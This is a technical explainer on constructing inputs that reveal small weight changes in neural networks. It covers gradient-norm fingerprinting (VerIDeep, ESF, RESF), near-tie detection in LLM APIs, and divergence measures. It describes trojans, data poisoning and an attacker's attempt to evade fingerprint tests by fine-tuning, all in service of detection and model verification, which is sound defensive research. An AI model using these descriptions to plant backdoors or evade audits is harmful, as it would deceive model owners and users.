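# Constructing inputs on which small weight changes alter a model's representations and similarity judgements

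## What a weight change does to a model's view of its inputs

A neural network computes its answers from an input and its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the answers are good. Changing some of the weights after training produces a slightly different model, which behaves almost identically to the original on most inputs but very differently on a few. Since at least 2018, researchers have published methods for finding or constructing such inputs.

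A *sensitive input* is one chosen or built so that small changes to a model's weights alter the model's response to it. Some papers call it a "fingerprint" or "sensitive sample". It can be a photograph, a sentence or a string of near-gibberish. It is always used to compare two versions of a model, by giving both the same input and checking how far their responses differ.

### One sentence through a model

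A language model given the prompt "The capital of France is" first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then go through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the lists it receives with its own weights, mixes in information from other tokens, and passes new lists to the next layer. The list a layer computes for an input is the input's *representation* at that layer. Real models use thousands of numbers per token, but suppose a toy model uses three and its final representation of the prompt is $r = (2, 1, 0)$.

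One more set of weights turns $r$ into a score, or *logit*, for every token that could come next. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, write this step as $z = Wr + b$, where $W$ has one row of weights per token and $b$ is a list of fixed offsets. Suppose the toy model has only three tokens and no offsets. The rows are (1.5, 1, 0) for "Paris", (1, 0, 1) for "Lyon" and (0, 1, 0) for "the". Multiplying each row by $r$ entry by entry and adding the products gives "Paris" a logit of 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 4, "Lyon" a logit of 2 and "the" a logit of 1.

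The *softmax* function converts logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the *temperature*, which the user or the operator sets. At $T = 1$ the toy model gives "Paris" a probability of 84%, "Lyon" 11% and "the" 4%. The probability of "Paris" rises to 98% at $T = 0.5$ and falls to 63% at $T = 2$. The model draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, so an unaltered model can give different answers to the same prompt. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 100%, unless two tokens tie for the top.

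Changing a single weight, the first number in the row for "Paris", from 1.5 to 1.4 lowers the logit for "Paris" on the original prompt from 4 to 3.8 and its probability from 84% to 82%. "Paris" is still the top answer. Suppose a second prompt, "The French city most worth a visit is", has the representation (2, 0, 0.9). Before the change, "Paris" scores 3.0 and "Lyon" 2.9. After it, "Paris" scores 2.8 and "Lyon" still scores 2.9, so the answer at temperature zero switches to "Lyon". Someone who checked only the top answer to the original prompt would miss the change. The second prompt reveals it because its top two answers were nearly tied, and Chauvin and colleagues built a detection method on such near-ties.

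### When two inputs count as alike

Representations also make it possible to compare inputs with each other. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers when each is drawn as an arrow:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions.

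Suppose a help-desk search tool receives question A, "How do I reset my password?", represented as (1, 2, 2). Its two stored questions are B, "I can't log in", represented as (2, 1, 2), and C, "How do I change my username?", represented as (2, 3, 1). The cosine of A and B is 8 / (3 × 3), about 0.889. The cosine of A and C is 10 / (3 × 3.742), about 0.891. The tool returns C because its cosine with A is higher, by about 0.002.

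Suppose a weight change raises the third number of A from 2 to 2.1 and, for simplicity, leaves B and C unchanged. The cosines become 0.891 for B and 0.880 for C, so the tool now returns B. Neither score moved by more than about 0.011, yet the person at the help desk sees a different page. A *similarity judgement* can mean either the score or the choice of whether B or C is closer to A. The score changes gradually with the weights, while the choice changes only when the margin crosses zero.

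### Ways to change the weights

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses $\theta$ for the weights before an update, $\theta'$ for the weights after it and $\Delta = \theta' - \theta$ for the change. Several quite different procedures produce a $\Delta$.

A *factual edit* changes weights so that the model gives a new answer about one chosen fact, for instance that the capital of France is Lyon, and keeps its other answers. *Unlearning* aims to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a new and usually much smaller dataset. *Pruning* sets weights that seem to matter little to zero. *Quantisation* stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which rounds it slightly. An attacker can also plant a *trojan*, a weight change that makes the model fail only when the input contains a secret trigger.

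A weight change can be small in two ways. Quantisation changes nearly all of a model's weights slightly, while an edit may rewrite only one part of the network.

Ordinary inputs reveal little about whether a model has been compressed or trojaned. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) cites a compression of the image classifier VGG-16 that shrank its storage 49-fold and reduced its accuracy by 0.33%. Its example of a trojan is a face-recognition model that identifies people correctly unless they wear a particular pair of glasses, in which case it identifies them all as one fixed individual. A customer who doesn't know about the glasses could test many ordinary photographs without detecting the trojan.

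### The reverse of an adversarial example

Readers who have met *adversarial examples* will find part of this familiar. An adversarial example is an input with a small, often invisible alteration that makes a model give a wrong answer. The weights stay fixed and the input moves. With a sensitive input, the input stays fixed and the weights move. He and colleagues set the two conditions side by side:

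$$\text{adversarial example:}\quad f_\theta(x + \Delta x) \neq f_\theta(x)$$

$$\text{sensitive input:}\quad f_\theta(z') \neq f_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(z')$$

He and colleagues also make $z'$ by slightly altering a natural image $z$, which can cause confusion. They alter the image only to construct the input. They then compare the original and changed models' answers on $z'$, rather than one model's answers on $z$ and $z'$. The original model's answer on $z'$ can be right or wrong, as long as the changed model gives a different one.

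The two also differ in the access they need. *White-box* access means seeing a model's weights and the gradients that show how its output depends on them. *Black-box* access means sending queries and seeing only the answers. Attackers can build adversarial examples with either. He and colleagues need white-box access to the original model to build a sensitive input, but only black-box access to the suspect model to use it. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply the same division to large language models in *ESF*. Black-box answers vary in detail. A classifier may return a probability for every class, a short ranked list, or a single label.

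"Grey-box" has no settled meaning. Chauvin and colleagues use it to mean access to the log probabilities of a model's outputs, which only a fraction of public services disclose. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean knowing the model's architecture, or knowing that someone has applied a particular unlearning procedure.

### Why build such inputs

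The oldest motive is to check that a served model is the one the provider promised. Many people reach a model through an API, an interface that accepts queries over the internet, and some go through resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. They audited 24 endpoints (each a reseller's offer of one named model) from three of these resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers.

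A drop like that can be spotted without a specially built input. It suggests a different model altogether, though an unstable service could also lower a score. Subtler substitutions are harder to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) considers a reseller that charges for the advertised model but runs a quantised variant of it. Asking for a checksum of the weights would not settle the matter, as He and colleagues point out, because a dishonest provider can send the original file's checksum while serving another file. Anthropic's research prototype FlashProve lets a provider generate a cryptographic proof of which model answered, but the provider has to cooperate. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, says a proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time of processing the prompt. The test by He and colleagues takes fewer than ten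 ordinary queries.

People who edit models can also use sensitive inputs to find what an edit or an unlearning run changed beyond its target. Shankar and colleagues explain that these side effects occur because the weights that carry one fact also carry others. Luo and colleagues test how far a change spreads with two sets of questions, one whose answers should change and one whose answers should stay the same. They report that edits often spread too far, especially edits to broad concepts, and that unlearning mostly spreads too little. However, both sets contain only questions that a generator produced in advance. Searching for the inputs on which the old and new models disagree most can reveal damage that such questions miss.

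The remaining reason to construct such inputs is to test systems that act on similarity scores, such as document search, duplicate detection and recommendation. Their designers would like to know how small a weight change can reorder the results, and for which inputs. The risk is greater when a system stores its documents' representations and computes a new one only for the query. After an update, it compares representations from two different models unless the whole store is recomputed. There is less direct evidence for this use than for checking a served model, because He, Bai, Chauvin and their colleagues all compare labels or tokens, not similarity scores.

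### Whether the change is known

Most later choices depend on whether the person searching has both versions of the model or only the original.

Anyone with both versions of a model, such as an engineer who has just edited it or a developer compressing it before release, can run inputs through both, measure the gap $\Delta$ and look for inputs that widen it. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, reports that developers seldom do this. They evaluate the full-precision model and apply the result to the compressed one. In his tests, quantised models kept passing the standard refusal checks and multiple-choice bias questions, while roughly a quarter of their open-ended answers contained stereotypes. That share ranged only from about 24% to 27% across the compression levels, and Ferrara calls it uncertain that more compression means more bias, so the figures are little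 guide to how much harm the compression did. They do show that a model can pass the usual checks and still fail on a kind of input that the checks leave out.

Someone who has only the original model does not know what the change is, and it may not have happened yet. In the setting that He and colleagues study, a customer uploads a model to a cloud provider and can afterwards only query whatever the provider runs. The customer must therefore prepare inputs on which almost any weight change would alter the model's output. Chauvin and colleagues study a user with even less information, who never had the weights and has only a record of earlier answers. That user wants to know whether the same weights produced today's answers and the recorded ones.

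No single input responds to every weight change. In the toy model, the prompt about the capital of France has the representation (2, 1, 0), so any change to the third weight in a row of $W$ is multiplied by zero and doesn't affect the logits. The prompt about the city worth a visit has 0.9 as its third number, so raising the third weight for "Lyon" from 1 to 1.2 increases the logit for "Lyon" from 2.9 to 3.08 and puts it ahead of "Paris". Because a single input also misses some changes in real networks, He et al. used a small set of inputs that together activate as many parts of the network as possible. Someone who knows $\Delta$ doesn't need that coverage and can choose inputs that respond to the weights that changed.

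### The task in order

The first step is always to measure how strongly the model's response to an input changes when the weights change. The next is to choose an objective, which defines what kind of change counts. A shift in the output probabilities, a new top answer, a lower cosine similarity and a flipped choice between B and C are different targets, and an input that works very well for one may be useless for another.

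The next step is to search for inputs that score highly on the objective. For images, He and colleagues start from a natural picture and repeatedly adjust its pixels in the direction that raises the measured sensitivity. Text is harder to adjust this way because tokens are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts.

The search must also keep pixel values between 0 and 255 and the final image close to the original. A provider who recognises a test query can route it to the advertised model and serve a cheaper one to everyone else, so a sensitive input should look like an ordinary query, which for text means it should be fluent.

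Finally, the test must distinguish a weight change from everything else that alters an answer. If a classifier always returns the same label for the same image, one unexpected label is enough to detect a change. A language model that samples its tokens can give different answers with the same weights, so Bai and colleagues record every token the original model would plausibly produce at chosen positions and report a change only when a token outside that set appears. Answers can also change for reasons other than sampling or a weight change. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* warns that a new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) can shift the answers enough to look like a substitution. In the 2025 incidents that Chauvin and colleagues cite, altered system prompts changed the behaviour of Grok on X three times, and infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded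 answers for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point.

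## Measuring how strongly one input responds to a weight change

In the toy model, lowering the first "Paris" weight by 0.1 cut the "Paris" logit for the capital-of-France prompt by 0.2, because the model multiplies that weight by 2, the first number in the prompt's representation (2, 1, 0). This multiplier is the *derivative* of the logit with respect to the weight. Measuring an input's sensitivity means collecting such derivatives for every weight and every output.

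### The Jacobian

Let $f(\theta, x)$ be the list of outputs a model with weights $\theta$ computes for input $x$. The outputs can be logits, probabilities or the numbers in a representation. The *Jacobian* $J(x)$ is a table of derivatives with one row per output and one column per weight. A Taylor expansion around the original weights gives

$$f(\theta + \Delta, x) = f(\theta, x) + J(x)\,\Delta + \text{remainder}$$

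For small changes to a smooth network, the remainder shrinks with the square of the size of $\Delta$, so halving the change cuts it to about a quarter. Dropping it leaves the first-order rule:

$$f(\theta + \Delta, x) - f(\theta, x) \approx J(x)\,\Delta$$

The toy model's last layer has nine weights and three logits, so its Jacobian has three rows and nine columns. The row for the "Paris" logit contains (2, 1, 0) in the columns for the "Paris" weights and zeros in the other six. The rule is exact here because the logits are a linear function of these weights, but it is only approximate for weights in earlier layers, whose effects pass through the rest of the network.

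The full Jacobian of a language model is too large to store. With half a billion weights and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it would have 75 trillion entries. If $\Delta$ is known, automatic differentiation can compute the product $J\Delta$ directly, using a small multiple of the compute needed to run the model once. Running both models and subtracting their outputs is even simpler and gives the exact difference for a change of any size. The product is still useful for diagnosis because it is a sum with one term per layer, so it shows which layer's changes account for most of the shift on a given input.

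### When the change is unknown

Someone who has only the original model can compute $J$ but has no $\Delta$ to multiply it by. One way round this is to average over possible changes. Bai and colleagues assume a random change that has zero mean and favours no direction:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top] = \frac{\rho^2}{d}\,I$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights, $\rho$ is the typical size of the whole change and $I$ is the identity matrix. Gaussian noise of the right size fits this description, and so does a point drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius $\rho$. The expected squared change in the output is then

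$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(J\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]\,J^\top\right) = \frac{\rho^2}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}(JJ^\top) = \frac{\rho^2}{d}\,\lVert J \rVert_F^2$$

The first step uses the fact that a vector's squared length equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the vector times its own transpose. $J$ can be moved outside the average because it depends on the input and the original weights, not on $\Delta$. The *Frobenius norm*, $\lVert J \rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J$. Under this assumption, an input whose $J$ has twice the Frobenius norm has four times the expected squared output change.

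The Frobenius norm of the logits measures how far they move but ignores how far the top answer was ahead. In the toy model, each of the three logits for the capital-of-France prompt contributes 2² + 1² + 0² = 5, so the squared norm is 15. For the prompt about the city most worth a visit, with representation (2, 0, 0.9), the squared norm is 3 × 4.81 = 14.43. The capital-of-France prompt scores slightly higher, even though it was the other prompt's answer that switched to "Lyon".

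### VerIDeep and its results

The use of this norm to build test inputs goes back to VerIDeep, the 2018 method of He and colleagues. They began with the input they would ideally like to find, the one that maximises

$$\lVert f(W + \Delta w, x) - f(W, x) \rVert_2^2$$

where $W$ is the set of weights under consideration. Because they did not know $\Delta w$, they replaced the difference in each output $f_i$ with its first-order approximation and then treated the square of that as proportional to the squared gradient norm. Adding up the outputs gives their sensitivity score:

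$$S(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(W, x)}{\partial W} \right\rVert_F^2$$

The proportionality derived above holds only on average over directions. For a particular weight change, the squared shift in an output can range from zero, when the change is perpendicular to the gradient, to the product of the squared lengths of the change and the gradient.

He and colleagues counted only the last layer's weights, on the grounds that every known attack modified that layer and that the output is most sensitive to it. In their notation the outputs are softmax probabilities $p$, and this affects which images score well. Leaving aside the offsets, the last-layer norm splits into two factors:

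$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial p}{\partial W} \right\rVert_F = \lVert \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top \rVert_F \;\lVert a \rVert$$

The vector $a$ is the representation that enters the last layer. With two classes, the other factor is 0.5 when the classes are equally probable and about 0.02 when one has a probability of 99%. Maximising the score therefore favours images for which the classes are almost equally probable, as well as images whose representations have a large norm.

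The first version of the method detected more than 99% of attacks with fewer than ten queries. The 2019 version, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* by He, Zhang and Lee, raised the detection rate to 99.95%. An attack counted as detected when the modified model gave at least one image in the test set a different top label than the original model did. The table shows how often the test missed each attack.

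| Attack | Task | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan with a secret trigger | Recognising faces | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Poisoning: stop signs get any wrong label | Reading traffic signs | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Poisoning: stop signs become "speed 100 km/h" | Reading traffic signs | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Compression to a quarter of the size | Classifying small photographs | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

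The owner of the traffic-sign model needed two constructed images to miss at most one attack in a thousand. With ordinary photographs, the owner needed 125 for the version of the attack with any wrong label and 116 for the "speed 100 km/h" version. Photographs with added noise, rotation or distortion worked better than the originals but not as well as the constructed images. The method also raised no false alarms, because these classifiers involve no randomness.

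He et al. also tested a change that was not designed by an attacker, adding Gaussian noise to a randomly chosen 1% of the weights in a single-layer face recogniser. They detected the change more than 95% of the time. This test is the closest to the random change in the derivation, although it altered only 1% of the weights.

Detection depended heavily on how much detail the service returned. With the top three labels, a single constructed image detected all four attacks in the table every time, including compression, which it missed about half the time with only the top label. The order of the lower-ranked labels evidently changes more easily than the top label does. Probabilities rounded to two decimal places helped less against compression, partly because most of the top probabilities rounded to 100%.

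An attacker could try to evade detection by fine-tuning the tampered model on sensitive inputs until it answers them as the original would. When He and colleagues tried this with different inputs from the owner's, detection improved. In the attack that gave stop signs any wrong label, the miss rate for one image fell from 12.26% to 4.82%. They attribute the improvement to the extra training moving the weights further from the original, which made the tampering easier to detect with the owner's images.

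These results come from image classifiers with at most 16 layers. In *RESF*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B by treating the most probable token as a class label. With one input, the adapted method detected 12% to 15% of poisoned models, compared with 14% to 24% for unoptimised inputs. They attribute the lower rate to the randomness of sampled tokens. But they used their own statistical test for the unoptimised inputs and a simple comparison of top tokens for the adapted method, so we can't tell from these figures whether the gradient score or the test caused the difference.

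### Changes concentrated in a few directions

Averaging over all directions assumes that none is more likely than another. Many real weight changes are far from that. The simplest concentrated change to a layer's weight matrix is a *rank-one* change, the product of a column vector $u$ and a row vector $v^\top$. If $k$ is the vector that enters the layer for some input, the layer's output shifts by

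$$(uv^\top)k = u\,(v \cdot k)$$

The shift is along the vector $u$, and the dot product $v \cdot k$ determines its size for a given input.

Suppose a layer receives and returns 4,096 numbers, and its weight change has Frobenius norm 0.5, with $v$ of length 1 and $u$ of length 0.5. If an input's layer vector $k$ has length 10 and points along $v$, then $v \cdot k = 10$ and the output shifts by 5. If $k$ has the same length but a random orientation, $v \cdot k$ is typically about 10/√4096, or 0.16, and the output shifts by about 0.08, which is 64 times less.

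The Frobenius norm of the layer's Jacobian depends on the input only through the length of $k$, so it is √4096 × 10 = 640 for both inputs. The formula for a random change of norm 0.5 therefore predicts a typical shift of about 0.08 for either of them. This is correct for noise spread evenly over the whole matrix and about right for the randomly oriented input in the rank-one case, but it is 64 times too small for the aligned input. Ranking inputs by this norm would not favour the aligned input, which reveals the change best.

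If the weight change is known, inputs can be ranked by $|v \cdot k|$ to find those that respond most strongly. If it is unknown, the only way to guard against missing it is to use a set of inputs whose layer vectors point in many directions. Five vectors span at most 5 of the 4,096 dimensions, and a rank-one change whose $v$ is orthogonal to all five leaves the layer's output for those inputs unchanged.

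When training updates a layer, the gradient of its matrix is a sum of terms, each the product of an error signal and the layer vector of a training example. The directions in $v$ therefore come from the training examples, so text similar to the fine-tuning data is more likely to align with $v$ than random text is.

LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer, which is a sum of a few rank-one changes. Bai and colleagues tested inputs they had built to respond to general weight changes. On five language models fine-tuned on clean data, a single input detected LoRA in 56% to 80% of trials and full fine-tuning in 72% to 100%. LoRA was harder to detect on all five models, as the rank-one example suggests. This is weak evidence, though, because Bai and colleagues did not match the sizes of the changes, and LoRA may have moved the weights less. With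 five inputs per test, detection was at least 99.8% for both.

### A cheaper score for language models

Gradient-norm scores take a lot of computation to maximise. The score is built from derivatives, so working out how to change the input to raise it requires second derivatives. Hu and colleagues, whose method has the same problem, needed about 8 hours on two Nvidia H20 GPUs to make 100 inputs for a model with 7 billion weights. They had to process the inputs one at a time because standard software averages gradients over a batch.

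ESF, the method of Bai and colleagues, avoids second derivatives in two steps. The opening step is to argue that one layer can stand in for all of them. Let $S_i(x)$ be the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian for layer $i$ alone. They claim that for any two layers there are positive constants, the same for every input, such that

$$C^{\min}_{ij}\,S_j(x) \le S_i(x) \le C^{\max}_{ij}\,S_j(x)$$

If that holds, an input can't be extremely sensitive in one layer and almost insensitive in another. They conclude that raising any single layer's sensitivity raises the total.

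The other step is to pick the last layer, where the gradient norm has a simple form. The logits are $W_L a + b$, as in the toy model, and each logit's derivative with respect to its own row of weights is $a$. With $d_L$ logits,

$$S_L(x) = \sqrt{d_L}\;\lVert a \rVert$$

For the capital-of-France prompt this gives √3 × √5 = √15, which matches the squared norm of 15 found earlier. Since $d_L$ never changes, maximising the last layer's sensitivity means maximising the length of the *penultimate representation* $a$, the vector that enters the last layer. This maximisation takes only ordinary gradients. On average across five models, ESF needed 71.5% less time and 37.3% less memory than maximising the gradient over all layers. For LLaMA-3-8B the time per input fell from 1,017 to 299 seconds.

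The claim about layers rests on three assumptions. The slope of every activation function must stay between two positive bounds. No weight matrix may shrink any vector to nearly nothing. The normalisation steps between layers, which rescale each representation to a standard size, must not stretch or shrink vectors beyond fixed limits. Bai and colleagues concede that SwiGLU, the activation used in many current models, can have a negative slope, but argue that this happens too rarely to matter.

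Two runs on Qwen-2.5-0.5B checked both steps. The first adjusted an input for 1,000 optimization steps to raise the last layer's gradient norm, and recorded the gradient norms for the last one, two and three layers and for the whole network. These four norms followed a similar trend. The second run raised the length of the penultimate representation, and the last layer's gradient norm rose with it.

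### Testing the shortcut

The proof is weaker than the experiments. It guarantees that raising one layer's sensitivity raises another's only if the first increases by a factor larger than the ratio of the constants in the inequality, although Bai and colleagues state that any increase is enough. If that ratio is 1,000, doubling one layer's sensitivity does not guarantee any rise in the other's. In their proof, the ratio also grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. If the upper and lower bounds for each layer differ by a factor of two, twenty layers give a ratio above one million.

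The lower bound fails for standard normalisation. The proof requires changes in every direction to survive this step, but normalisation nearly removes any change along the vector's own direction. For example, multiplying a vector by 1.1 before normalisation leaves the result almost unchanged.

Their link from sensitivity to detection has a similar flaw. It uses the inequality $\lVert J\Delta \rVert \ge \lVert J \rVert_F \lVert \Delta \rVert$, but the product of the norms is an upper limit on $\lVert J\Delta \rVert$, not a lower one. In the rank-one example that product is 640 × 0.5 = 320, yet even the perfectly aligned input shifts by only 5. For Gaussian changes, the mean length of $J\Delta$ is still at least about 80% of the value from the Frobenius formula, but this doesn't guarantee a minimum shift for any particular edit.

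A more practical question is what the search has left to maximise once the model has normalised its representation. Many language models use a step called RMSNorm just before the last layer. It divides a vector $h$ of $n$ numbers by their root mean square and multiplies each result by a learned gain $g_i$. The length that comes out satisfies

$$\lVert a \rVert^2 = n\,\frac{\sum_i g_i^2 h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2}$$

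The length depends only on the direction of $h$, so doubling every number in $h$ leaves it unchanged. It is at most $\sqrt{n}$ times the largest gain. For example, if $n = 4$ and the gains are 1, 1, 1 and 3, then $h = (1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $h = (5, 5, 5, 5)$ both give a length of 3.46, while $h = (0, 0, 0, 7)$ gives the maximum of 6. If all four gains were equal, every input would get the same score, so a search could not find a better one.

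In practice gains differ, so maximising the representation's length pushes it towards the few coordinates with the largest gains. The logits then respond strongly to the last-layer weights that multiply those coordinates and hardly at all to the other last-layer weights. ESF partly compensates for this by choosing inputs whose representations lie far apart.

Measuring the length of $h$ before normalisation would avoid the ceiling, but the measurement would no longer be tied to the logits, because normalisation removes the raw length before the last layer. A longer $h$ can even shrink the effect of weight changes made earlier in the network. If such a change shifts $h$ by a fixed amount perpendicular to $h$, normalisation divides the shift by the root mean square of $h$, so doubling the length of $h$ halves the shift that reaches the last layer.

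The shortcut has the least support in early layers. The effect of changing an early weight depends on the vector that entered that layer and on how strongly later layers amplify the result, and the length of $a$ measures neither. The Qwen check doesn't show whether the shortcut works for early layers, because its curves cover the last three layers and a total that includes them. A rise in the total could come entirely from those three layers. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned whole models, applied LoRA, and fine-tuned only the last three layers, but never changed early layers alone.

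On poisoned models in which only the last three layers had changed, the full gradient detected 62.2% with one input on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, and the shortcut detected 47.6%. The full gradient also detected more on the other four models, by 2 to 10 percentage points. With five inputs, both methods detected at least 99.6%. The shortcut is therefore less sensitive even to changes near the end of the network, where it should work best, but a few extra queries make up for this. Nobody has shown that the same holds for a change confined to the first layers.

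The shortcut also drops the factor in VerIDeep's score that favours near-ties. Suppose the toy model's representation of the capital-of-France prompt doubles from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0). Lowering the first "Paris" weight by 0.1 now cuts the logit by 0.4, twice as much as before, but it changes the probability of "Paris" less. Because the logits have also doubled, that probability starts at 98% instead of 84%, and the weight change lowers it by about 1 percentage point instead of nearly 3.

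### Where the first-order rule fails

The rule adds up the effects of separate weights without accounting for how they interact. For example, a linear network with one weight in each of two layers has output $w_2 w_1 x$. If both weights and the input are 1, raising both weights by 0.1 gives 1.21, close to the rule's prediction of 1.2, but raising both by 1 gives 4, while the rule predicts 3. Anyone who has both versions of a model can test for this by applying half of the weight change. If the output moves much more or less than half as far as it does under the full change, the change is too large for the rule.

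Hu and colleagues give a bound on how large is too large. Let $p^*$ be the probability of the top token and $G$ its gradient with respect to the weights, and suppose that moving the weights by a distance of 1 alters the gradient by at most $L$. After a change of size $\eta$ directly against the gradient, the new probability is at most

$$p^* - \eta\,\lVert G \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}L\eta^2$$

If $\eta$ is at most $\lVert G \rVert / L$, the token loses at least half as much as the first-order rule predicts. Hu and colleagues state this for any change of size $\eta$, but a change at right angles to $G$ has no first-order effect. They also did not estimate $L$, which would have taken too much computing, so a model owner can't use the bound to tell whether a particular fine-tuning run counts as small.

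Zero derivatives can also be misleading, because a larger weight change may still alter the output. Many networks use neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. While such a neuron is inactive, small changes to its incoming or outgoing weights have no effect. He et al. encountered this in their face model, where ten selected images together activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons and left about a fifth inactive. But if a neuron's input is −0.05 and a weight change raises it by 0.1, the neuron outputs 0.05, even though the derivative was zero before the change.

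Near-ties at low temperature cause the most extreme failures. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and no other token has a real chance. If a weight change gives one of them a lead of $m$ in its logit, its probability becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m/T)}$$

The slope of this curve at the tie is $1/(4T)$, which is 0.25 at $T = 1$ and 25 at $T = 0.01$. At the lower temperature, a lead of 0.05 raises the probability from 50% to 99.3%, but the first-order rule applied to the probability gives an impossible 175%. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, in language models, inputs on which two or more tokens share the highest logit become extremely sensitive to weight changes as the temperature falls towards zero. A tie does not make the logits themselves unusually sensitive, so applying the first-order rule to them and then computing the softmax exactly avoids the error above.

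## Choosing a divergence between output distributions

The Jacobian predicts how far each logit moves when the weights change. To rank inputs by these movements, a searcher has to combine them into one number. A *divergence* is such a number, equal to zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive when they differ. The common divergences give mostly similar results for small shifts in the output but different results for large ones. In a language model, the temperature affects whether a given weight change produces a small shift or a large one.

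### Five measures

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the original model gives to token $i$ after some prompt, and $q_i$ the probability that the changed model gives it. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ compares the original model's distribution over tokens, $p$, with the changed model's, $q$. It is the average, over tokens drawn from $p$, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the token is under $p$ than under $q$. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives the reverse KL divergence, which averages over tokens drawn from $q$ and usually has a different value. All logarithms here are natural.

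The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with their midpoint, $\bar p = (p+q)/2$, and so treats the two models alike:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\bar p) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The *squared Hellinger distance* and the *total variation distance* work directly on the differences:

$$D_{\mathrm{H}}^2 = \tfrac12\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2, \qquad D_{\mathrm{TV}} = \tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

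Total variation, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, is the easiest to interpret. If someone sees a single token and has to guess which of two equally likely models produced it, the best strategy is right with probability $(1 + D_{\mathrm{TV}})/2$.

### Small changes and Fisher information

Write $q_i = p_i + \delta_i$, with each $\delta_i$ much smaller than $p_i$. The $\delta_i$ add up to zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives

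$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \sum_i p_i\left(-\frac{\delta_i}{p_i} + \frac{\delta_i^2}{2p_i^2}\right) = \frac12\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{p_i}$$

The reverse KL divergence has the same approximation. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint of the two, which halves the differences and quarters their squares, so the factor becomes 1/8. The squared Hellinger distance also has a factor of 1/8, since $\sqrt{p_i+\delta_i}-\sqrt{p_i}$ is about $\delta_i/(2\sqrt{p_i})$.

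The first-order rule links $\delta_i$ to the weights. If $g_i$ is the gradient of $\log p_i$ with respect to the weights, then $\delta_i \approx p_i\, g_i\cdot\Delta$, and the sum becomes

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{p_i} \approx \Delta^\top F(x)\,\Delta, \qquad F(x) = \sum_i p_i\, g_i g_i^\top$$

The matrix $F(x)$ is the *Fisher information* of the output for input $x$. For a given small weight change, both KL divergences equal half of $\Delta^\top F \Delta$, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence and squared Hellinger distance equal an eighth of it. All four therefore rank inputs in the same order.

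Chauvin and colleagues prove an equivalent formula that is easier to interpret. Let $s_i$ be the amount by which the weight change shifts logit $i$, and let $\bar s$ be the average shift, weighted by the probabilities. Then

$$\Delta^\top F\,\Delta = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_i p_i\,(s_i - \bar s)^2$$

The sum is the variance of the logit shifts, so a weight change that raises every logit equally contributes nothing. A change that moves only the logits of very improbable tokens contributes almost nothing. The Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian includes both in full.

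With two tokens, only the gap between their logits matters. If the gap is $m$ and the weight change shifts it by $s$, the formula reduces to

$$\Delta^\top F\,\Delta = \frac{p(1-p)\,s^2}{T^2}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the leading token. Take a shift of 0.2 at $T = 1$. If the tokens are tied, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 and the KL divergence is about 0.0050. If the gap is 5, the leading token has a probability of 99.3% and the KL divergence is about 0.00013, some 38 times smaller.

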